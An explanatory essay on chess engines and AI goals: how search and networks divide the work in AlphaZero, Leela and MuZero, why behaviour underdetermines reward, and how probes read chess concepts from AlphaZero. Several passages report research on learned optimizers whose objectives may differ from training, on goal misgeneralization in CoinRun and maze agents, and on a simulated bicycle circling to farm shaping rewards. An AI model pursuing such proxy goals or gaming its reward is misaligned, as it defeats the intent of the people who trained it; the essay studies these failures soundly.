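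Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had several programs play one another, 400 games per pair, and tested them on 10,000 puzzles. A program had to find every move of a puzzle's solution to get credit.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
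| AlphaZero, value head only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 95.4% |

Choosing a move with only the value head still takes a little search, because the program has to score the position after each legal move. The policy head can pick a move from the current position alone. Adding 400 rounds of search to the policy head gains 693 Elo points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, so each would be expected to score about 98% and 96%, respectively, against the same program using only its policy head. 400 rounds is a small search compared with those in AlphaZero's 2017 match.

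The puzzle results also fit the way Schut and colleagues describe the roles of the network and the search in an appendix to their paper. They say the network picks out the important features of a position and suggests candidate moves, much as a human player would, and the search works out what follows. General principles aren't enough in some endgames and attacking positions, where a player has to calculate. They give no measurements, but the puzzles test the claim fairly, since most depend on exact sequences of moves. AlphaZero's policy head fails on nearly half of the puzzles, and the full program fails on fewer than one in twenty.

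Leela's value head, which scores each legal move once, comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 rounds of search. AlphaZero needs a search tree that someone could inspect to play at its level, while Leela's value head builds no tree. How well a program plays is therefore a poor guide to how much of its reasoning can be inspected. A network may also look ahead internally without building a tree.

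*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines T82, the Leela network in the table, and identifies it as a transformer, the type of network also used for language models. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional, but they had no official account of its design at the time.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their own largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations. They gave the engine 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in positions from ten million human games, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. The network was still 412 points weaker than Stockfish with the same time limit, so it had learned some of the search's results but not all of them.

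Ratings for such networks depend heavily on the opponents. The 270-million-parameter network was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess but 2,299 in the engine tournament. *CHSM8* (2026) rated it at 2,505 against Stockfish, below a 136-million-parameter version at 2,584, the reverse of the order Ruoss and colleagues found. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network using only its policy head won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100. Five games against one person can't establish a rating, but they suggest that the network is considerably stronger than that player.

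A policy head's rating when tested without search may also understate how well a network could play if it were trained to play that way. *Beyond Search-Imitation* explains that the head is trained on positions from games played with search. Without search, it plays worse moves and reaches different kinds of positions, which its training prepared it for less well.

More recent experiments in *CHSM8* include a small engine called ChessLFM, which gains 314 points from its own search but takes about 30 times as long over each move. In direct games, ChessLFM with search is still about 50 to 70 points behind two networks that choose their moves in a single pass.

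*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a much larger gain, from 1,658 Elo for the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 rounds of search. The last tenfold increase in search contributed only 137 of those points. The original network also played better than a smaller network trained to copy it, even with a tenth as much search, reaching about 3,114 with 10,000 rounds compared with the smaller network's 2,873 with 100,000.

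That result supports Kulveit's claim that shifting effort from the network to the tree weakens play, although the original network without any search was far weaker than either. The leading engines still use both a network and tree search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a standard computer chess list rated Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444 on 19 April 2026. *Chessformer* reports that its new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating.

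### When the policy and the value disagree

The loss function trains the policy head to match the search and the value head to predict the result, but it doesn't require the two heads to agree. Grupen and colleagues found that they often disagree. The policy may put a high probability on a winning move while the value head predicts a loss.

They began with tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check the network's value for every legal position against the true result. Their AlphaZero soon learned to play perfectly, yet many of its value predictions were wrong. On about 4% of positions it was badly wrong, confidently predicting a win in a lost position or a loss in a won one. The largest errors were in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training.

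For larger games, Grupen and colleagues searched deliberately for AlphaZero's errors. They had it play against itself, always choosing the move its search gave the lowest probability, which led it into positions it would normally avoid. After 100,000 games, they had found over 10,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board and over 50,000 in Connect Four. Such errors are therefore easy to find with a deliberate search, but these counts don't measure how often they occur in normal play.

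To measure disagreement, they gave each move a probability proportional to e<sup>v</sup>, where v is the value of the position after that move. They then compared these probabilities with the search's using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. On the misjudged positions, the average divergence was 1.41 for 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 for Connect Four.

Some of that may come from the conversion. Suppose one of nine legal moves wins and the other eight lose. A value head that is right about all nine would still give the winning move a probability of only 48% after the conversion. If the search put every visit on that move, the divergence would be 0.73, even though the two agree on which move wins. The individual cases in which the policy picks a winning move and the value head predicts a loss are better evidence of a contradiction.

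Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement by sometimes having AlphaZero use the value head to choose its training moves. They also trained it on rotated, reflected and colour-reversed versions of positions where its values were inconsistent. Together, these changes cut the divergence by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56% in Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, an AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions still had high divergence, even though it learned very accurate values.

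These experiments used small networks and at most 50 rounds of search per move, so they can't show how often the chess version's two heads disagree. In the puzzle results from Ruoss and colleagues, though, AlphaZero's value head solved 82% of the puzzles and its policy head 56%, so the two must have chosen different moves at some point in at least 26% of them.

The search can hide such contradictions, because it may still find the best move when only the policy or only the value is sound. This helps the program's results but makes its tree harder to interpret, since a correct move can come with a wrong assessment of the position. The assessments are least reliable in unusual lines, which a person is likely to explore when asking why the program rejected a natural-looking alternative.

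### MuZero's tree

A reader of AlphaZero's search tree can at least set up any of its positions on a board. This isn't possible with the tree of MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). One part of MuZero's network turns the current board into a set of numbers called an internal state. A second part takes an internal state and a move and predicts the next internal state. A third produces a policy and a value from any internal state. The search works much like AlphaZero's, but every point in the tree beyond the current position is an internal state that the network has predicted.

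Training requires MuZero's hidden states to lead to accurate policies, values and rewards several moves ahead, but not to be convertible back into board positions. MuZero also isn't given the rules that determine which moves are legal deeper in the tree. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, so making the tree harder to read did not obviously weaken its play.

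The moves in MuZero's principal variation have ordinary names, and someone can play them out on a real board if they are legal. But the resulting position may not match the one MuZero evaluated. One way to check is to feed the real board into the network and compare the internal state it produces with the one the search predicted. De Vries and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) and found that the two states could diverge as a line continued.

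In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to use its internal states to reconstruct its observations in 9×9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and several Atari video games. The reconstructions were better for the board games than for the Atari games. The predicted states became less accurate further into the future, but MuZero still played well because its search could make up for some of the errors. Training it to reconstruct observations may have made its internal states more readable than those of the original program.

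*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that differed from those it had encountered in training. This limits how far MuZero can improve its play by searching. It also makes the search tree a doubtful source of answers about moves MuZero would seldom choose, including many that a person would want to ask about.

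## Why a value estimate is not the same as a goal

AlphaZero's value head forecasts the result of the game from a given position, so each value combines how likely each result is with how much that result counts. The search steers towards positions with high values, but those values reflect the program's predictions as well as its goal.

On AlphaZero's scale of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the value head gives the same score, 0.2, to a sharp position that the program will win 60% of the time and lose 40%, and to a quiet one with 20% wins, 80% draws and no losses. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should choose the quiet position, while a player who has to win should choose the sharp one.

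Newer Leela networks give separate probabilities for a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). The search can then score a position as W + d × D − L, where d is what a draw is worth.

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | Score if d = 0 | Score if d = −0.5 | Score if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quiet | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The three probabilities are the program's predictions, and d, the value it places on a draw, is part of its goal. A reader can test the probabilities by playing many games from the position and counting the results, and can look up d in the program's settings. These checks help explain behaviour such as avoiding a draw by repetition. The program may place a low value on draws, or it may overestimate its chances of winning.

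The separation isn't perfect, because the probabilities forecast the results of games between players with particular aims. A player who counts a draw as nearly a loss will take more risks, and so win and lose more often. A network trained on games with d = 0 forecasts results for players who don't take those risks.

### Many rewards fit the same play

Someone who can't see inside a program can judge it only by its moves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, after each action and learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer starts from the policy and tries to work out the reward.

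The main difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that even an observer who knows the whole policy will find a large set of rewards that make it optimal. One of them is a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that this reward is the right one.

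With Daishi Harada, they had already described a whole family of rewards that optimal play cannot separate. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), they studied shaping, in which a trainer adds extra rewards as hints to speed up learning. The hints never change which policies are optimal if they have the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the position before action a and s′ is the position after it. The potential, Φ, can be any function that gives each position a number, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

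Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the trainer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip back and forth gains 1 point. With no time limit, the cyclist scores more by never reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

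A potential fixes the problem by also taking away 3 points for every move back. A round trip then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the hints were added. With γ = 1, the hints on any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every game ends at the same potential, this total doesn't depend on the moves in between, so the hints can't favour one way of playing over another.

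In chess, the potential could be the material balance, reset to zero when the game ends. The program would gain 3 points for winning a knight, lose 3 for losing one, and give back any remaining lead at the end. Its best moves would be the same as those of a program rewarded only for the result, but its value estimates would be different, because shaping lowers the value of each position by its potential. In a winning position with an extra queen, the ordinary value is 1 and the shaped value is 1 − 9 = −8, since the program still has to give back the nine points.

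The potential could also be the true value of the position. The program would then lose points for every mistake and gain nothing for good moves, and every position would have a value of zero under perfect play. So a won position can have a value of 1, −8 or 0 under the same perfect play, and none of those numbers is by itself a goal.

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together the rewards that a given kind of evidence can never distinguish, then ask whether the differences within a group affect the intended use. Someone who only wants to know the best move can ignore differences due to potential-based shaping. Their framework also implies that moves computed from a program's scores can't reveal more about its reward than the scores do, which is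 a reason to look inside the program if possible.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose the others, so their choices also show how strong their preferences are. They proved that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent in more situations, where it pursues the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

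*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behaviour can identify a goal. The observer has to see everything and be able to design new tests, and the agent has to maximise its utility perfectly, including in every new environment. No chess program plays perfectly, so an observer has to account for its mistakes.

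### Separating the planner from the reward

Mistakes make the problem much worse, because an agent's behaviour depends on how well it plans as well as on what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as p(R) = π. The planner p is whatever turns a reward R into a policy π, including any errors and biases. An observer who knows π perfectly still has to split it into p and R, and for a strong chess program these splits all fit:

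- The program wants to win and chooses good moves for that purpose.
- The program wants to lose and chooses terrible moves for that purpose.
- The program gets a point for playing exactly the moves it plays, and collects each point without looking ahead.
- The program wants nothing, and its planner produces the same moves whatever the reward is.

Observing more games can't show which explanation of the agent's goal is right, because each one predicts every move correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

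"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both the planner and the reward adds very little to the description, so "wants to lose and plans backwards" is about as simple as "wants to win and plans well". The other strange explanations are also short once you have a description of the policy.

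Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with people, whose biases make a sensible explanation long. It would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A chess engine is much easier to explain, because "alpha-beta search, with a win worth 1" is a short description. But simplicity alone isn't enough to distinguish that description from its double negative. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity depends on the programming language. They also acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is sensible.

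Their solution is to make assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from observation. With a search program, many of these assumptions are unnecessary because the planner is in the code. Stockfish uses minimax to get the best score it can, so nobody has to consider whether its goal is to lose and it plans badly. Knowing the planner still leaves ambiguities such as reward shaping, but it removes the ones that would let any goal fit the behavior.

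The observer's model of how the agent plans has to be accurate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how far an agent can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward becomes wrong. For example, an observer who assumed perfect planning would misread the goal of the program that keeps its rook because its search stops one move short of a win.

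AlphaZero's planner is only partly open to inspection, because its search depends on the network's priors. Someone who sees only its moves can't tell whether it searched a strong sacrifice and rejected it or never searched it at all.

Search can also keep a program's evaluation from showing in its play. Suppose Stockfish finds a forced mate in three and has searched every defence to the end. The rules determine the score of each final position, so the program doesn't use its evaluation. Its programmers could set a knight's value to −3 and it would still play the mate. In tic-tac-toe, a computer can easily search every game to the end, so a program could contain any evaluation without its play changing.

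A deeper search makes a program pursue the final result more reliably, but its play then reveals less about what it values on the way. Someone trying to learn the program's evaluation from its games therefore has to use positions where the search stopped early.

### Whether there is an objective to find

So far the goal has been written in code or inferred from play, but a trained network might also contain an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. If a trained model is an optimizer, its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

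Stockfish clearly meets this definition. AlphaZero with its tree search does too, although the scores it searches for are mostly learned forecasts. The network on its own is a harder case. Its training rewarded good forecasts of the search's output and the game's result, but that doesn't mean its weights contain a separate objective that it uses.

Critics argued that a large enough collection of heuristics might perform as well as an optimizer on realistic tasks without representing any objective. On this view, capable systems may be more like people, who don't seem to have a single fixed goal separate from their abilities. There might then be no single answer to what such a system would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

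Some tasks seem to need search. One example is a game that starts with a random string of text. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B, and after every turn a computer scrambles the string with a cryptographic hash, a function designed to have no useful patterns. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. A program can check all 1,024 possible sequences of moves almost instantly, but it's hard to see what a heuristic could learn from earlier games. Heuristics work much better in chess, as the single-pass networks show, so strong chess play doesn't prove that a network contains an objective.

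*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that networks don't encode goals directly at all. It includes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. A second model did no better than chance at identifying from the raw weights which task each network had learned. This is good evidence against this method of reading goals from raw weights. It's weaker evidence that the networks encoded no goals, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task, and running the networks on examples from both tasks might have distinguished them.

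### Agents whose goals looked right until something changed

Researchers don't need to settle what a goal is inside a network to test whether a description of the goal predicts behaviour in new conditions. Often two descriptions fit equally well during training but make different predictions afterwards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity. If the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralization.

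Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It could still dodge obstacles, so it hadn't simply failed to cope with new levels.

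Saying that an agent "runs to the end" could mean several things, such as that it heads for the end wall or that it just moves right. To find out which, researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which is consistent with just moving right.

Like AlphaZero, the agent had both a policy and a value estimate, and the two suggested different goals. The value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell as the agent passed through it. Across 950 images, it was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or removing the coin made no clear difference. Anyone who took the value estimate to be the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

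The estimate makes sense as a forecast. In training, an agent next to the wall was about to get 10 points, so being there predicted reward very well. Nothing in training required the network to distinguish what produces the reward from what comes before it. The same could happen in a chess network if some feature of a position nearly always accompanies winning without contributing to it.

Three more experiments produced similar confusions:

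- Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, it still went to the corner.
- Another agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests.
- A third earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

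The agent with the keys resembles a chess program that keeps winning material after it has enough to checkmate. Keys were useful in training because they were scarce, and the agent kept collecting them after extra keys had stopped being useful.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a misdirected agent was really goal-directed. In a small grid world, they compared how well pursuit of some goal and a fixed rule for moving each fitted an agent's path. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only 0.067 for the path of an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed. They could do this only because there were few possible goals, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

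### Inside the maze agent

These experiments relied on behaviour. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The agent was trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 region.

Mini and colleagues first tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so going to the corner was also a poor description of its goal. A simple model using three distances predicted where the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was physically close, even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it. They concluded that the network had more than one goal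 and that the maze influenced which one it pursued.

About halfway through the network, the activity in 11 of the 128 channels marked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze, a form of activation patching. In 200 mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move at the point of decision 40% of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and 11% of the time if it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry some other information.

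This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, and it gives a more accurate answer than either "cheese" or "corner". But it required a task with a visible goal at a particular place on a grid. It's much less obvious what the equivalent of a cheese channel would be for winning at chess, where the goal is the same in every game the network has seen.

### How much variety it takes

Changing the training conditions can prevent some of these mistakes. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and that agent could find coins anywhere.

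The share of training levels that must distinguish the true goal from a proxy, so that agents don't pursue the proxy, varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) mixed ordinary levels with levels in which the two goals led to different behaviour. In the task with cheese in a corner, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing ones. The keys and chests task also needed about 10%. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to stop agents going to the dish instead.

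Rare exceptions have little effect on an agent's average score. If each level is scored from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior on only 1% of levels, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave the proxy in place.

Their solution is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the training method shows it more of those levels. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried taught the agent the right goal when 1% of levels were telling. The most advanced version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was telling, but it used the exact best score for each level, which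 a separate algorithm had to calculate. When it used an estimated best score instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task.

Chess also has positions that distinguish a proxy from the goal, such as those in which a player can win only by giving up a rook. Self-play includes some of these positions. It has the advantage that nobody needs to identify the proxy in advance, because the opponent will exploit a program that keeps its rooks when it should give them up.

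An agent's earlier training can also affect its goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. Brown and Young then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 different pairs, with 100 trials per pair.

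The agents had consistent preferences, even among objects that had not been targets. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo-style score and used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in new pairings. They were right 89.73% of the time. After training on a second target, agents were still attracted to features of the first, including features the second didn't have. Two agents with the same final target could therefore have different preferences.

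Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. The objects and training were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to give a general rule about which feature a network will pick up. Brown and Young did make useful predictions within their own experiments. They summarised each agent's preferences with 10 numbers and modelled how training would change them, using the same 57 adjustable settings for all 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. However, they ran each agent's training only once and used one type of network, so the method may need refitting elsewhere.

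### Giving a system a new goal

Being able to change a goal is a strong test of whether someone has found it. In a search, the simplest way to change the goal is to edit the scores for the final results. Leela has a setting for the value of a draw, which is the d in the table of sharp and quiet positions. Changing it from 0 to −0.5 makes the search choose the sharp position from the next move on, without retraining. Setting it to −1 for White reproduces the scoring of an Armageddon game, in which a draw counts as a win for Black.

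KataGo, an open Go program, has a similar choice between winning and winning by more. Its network forecasts both the winner and the margin in points, and its settings give each a weight. Suppose one move has a 99% chance of winning narrowly and another has a 97% chance of winning easily. If only the result counts, the moves score 0.98 and 0.94. If a narrow lead adds 0.05 times the margin's weight and a large lead adds 0.6 times that weight, the program switches to the second move when the weight exceeds about 0.07. An outsider can predict the switch from the settings and the forecasts, then check it.

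These edits are easy because the networks already predict the results that matter. They would be less effective for a different kind of goal, such as winning with both knights still on the board. The search could check for the knights in finished games, but the network can't predict from an unfinished game whether they will survive. The network's priors would also direct the search towards moves that suited the old goal.

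Reversing the goal would cause even more trouble. Samuel's program could switch to give-away checkers by changing a sign, because a piece count is a fact about the board, whatever the players are trying to do. AlphaZero's value head forecasts the results of games in which both players try to win. If both started trying to lose, its forecasts would be wrong, and changing their sign wouldn't correct them.

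Retraining can fix the forecasts and the priors along with the scores. AlphaZero's value head is trained to predict the result of the game, so its developers could score a draw as −0.5 and train the network on new games. This takes far more computing than changing a setting, and the developers would have to test whether the network had learned what they intended. Brown and Young's results suggest that if the developers started from the old network, some of its preferences might remain.

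A third option is steering. Mini and colleagues chose a place in the maze and set the activation there in one cheese channel to a high value, changing just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network. The agent often went to that place and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by the average probability of each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 cheese channels. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also became less reliable for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

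John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a much more ambitious version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022). Suppose a trained system contains a general-purpose search that can work towards different targets, and its own concept of what people want. Researchers could find both and make that concept the target of the search. They wouldn't have to define human values or find training examples that single them out. Wentworth expects capable systems to have a search like this because solving a large problem involves solving many smaller ones, each with its own target.

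The proposal depends on the search having a place where someone can insert a new target. Leela's draw setting is such a place, but people designed it. A network made of heuristics might have no equivalent, or it might have many partial ones, as the maze agent seems to. It could also have preferences outside the search that would survive the change, and researchers have found a preference in Leela that nobody programmed into it.

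Even a clean search might depend on knowledge that suits only its old target, as AlphaZero's does. The system's concept of what people want would also have to be accurate in the situations a powerful search would select, which may be very different from those in which the concept formed. For example, the CoinRun agent's value estimate was accurate while the coin stayed by the wall, but a search that used it as a target would have led to walls without coins.

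## Which human chess concepts the AlphaZero network encodes

Wentworth's plan depends on finding a concept inside a network that matches a human one. AlphaZero is a hard test case because it learned chess by playing itself and never saw a human game. If its network still computes something like king safety, people can describe its judgements in words they already use. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for such concepts in the network without its search.

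### How the probes worked

AlphaZero's network passes a position through 20 layers before it reaches the policy and value heads. Each layer's activity consists of 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board. A probe estimates the value of one concept from one layer:

estimate = w · z + b

where z is the layer's activity, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a player is in check, another function turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the network alone. It also penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The probe therefore has to rely on a small part of the layer, and it is too simple to work out much chess by itself.

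McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict 93 scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, including forks, pins and isolated pawns. The positions came from 100,000 human games, and a typical probe was trained on 100,000 positions and tested on 30,000 others. The team trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps. This let them plot when in training and where in the network each concept appeared.

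They scored most probes by r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. An r² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average, and 0.75 means its squared errors are a quarter as large. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled accuracy in a similar way, so a probe that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6.

Three comparisons guard against giving the network too much credit. The first is a probe that reads the raw input, because some concepts are easy to read off the board without the network. The second is a probe trained on random targets, because 16,384 numbers might be enough to fit anything. The random targets scored zero everywhere. The third is a probe of the untrained network, because even random weights turn the board into many more numbers, some of which could be useful by chance.

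### What the probes found

After 64,000 training steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's total score from layer 10 of the network with an r² above 0.75. Before 16,000 steps, the r² was very low. Many other concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

Most concepts reached their best scores in the first half of the network. Checks and captures became easier to detect over several layers, probably because the network's filters cover only 3×3 squares at a time. Information about a bishop in one corner therefore takes several layers to reach the opposite corner.

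In well-trained networks, the linear probe's score for Stockfish's imbalance term, which includes the bonus for having both bishops, peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The score for threats did the same. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who had probed only the last layer might have concluded that the network never computed either concept.

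Some concepts, most of them involving pawns, hardly appeared. The best score for the number of a player's pawns on the same colour as their bishop was low, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. The probe could be at fault, because a position usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece, and a probe that can use only a few numbers may not be able to capture them all.

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

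McGrath and colleagues suggest that Stockfish and AlphaZero need different kinds of evaluation. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's. Counting the pieces puts White nine points behind, although the next move will restore the balance. This is not a problem for Stockfish, because its search continues through captures before using a score. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but 12 out of 12 is hard to attribute to chance, and this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they examined.

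Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on AlphaZero, because DeepMind has not released the network. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) applied the method to Leela networks with almost the same design, using eight concepts and a random control, and found results strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. Leela's networks first encoded whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Only the general shape of the results can be compared, since training steps in the two projects don't correspond. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) studied smaller versions of chess, which have no database of human games, so it used positions from self-play, with 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept.

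### Predicting the value head from chess concepts

A network can contain a concept without using it to judge positions. To find out which concepts go with a high evaluation, McGrath and colleagues reversed the procedure and predicted the value head's output from the concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is the value of a concept and each w is its weight. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the same range as the value head's output.

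"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first uses the difference in the number of each type of piece to predict the network's evaluation of a position. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the textbook values of the pieces relative to a pawn. The weighted sum goes through a tanh function, which keeps the prediction between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). If the weight on a pawn is 0.2, for example, being a pawn ahead predicts a value of 0.20, a knight ahead 0.54 and a queen ahead 0.95. The queen's weight is nine times the pawn's, but its predicted value is less than five times as large because the prediction can't exceed 1.

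The researchers then used six of Stockfish's broader terms. Across three training runs, material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. The 2021 version of the study put space much later, so its place in the order is less certain than material's. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became important only from about 32,000. Imbalance briefly gained a small weight and then lost it, which fits its disappearance from the later layers. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, also saw material come before king safety when he looked at games between versions of the network.

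These weights describe which concepts go with high forecasts from AlphaZero's value head in positions from human games. Nobody has shown that the value head adds up these terms, so the weights may not be AlphaZero's values in the way that Stockfish's old weights were its values. The concepts also overlap. A player with extra pieces usually has more squares to move them to, so the regression has to divide the credit between material and mobility.

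Even if the value head counted pieces, that would not show that AlphaZero wants pieces for their own sake, just as the CoinRun agent's high value estimates near the wall did not show that the wall was its goal. A better test would be whether the value head's forecast rises after a winning rook sacrifice. If it does, AlphaZero treats material as evidence about the result, which other evidence can outweigh.

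### One objective, four training runs

The second training run produced similar concepts, but different runs did not always produce the same preferences between moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the policy heads in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which White's bishop moves to b5 on the third move. Many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, the knight move to f6 (the Berlin defence) and the pawn move to a6.

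| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

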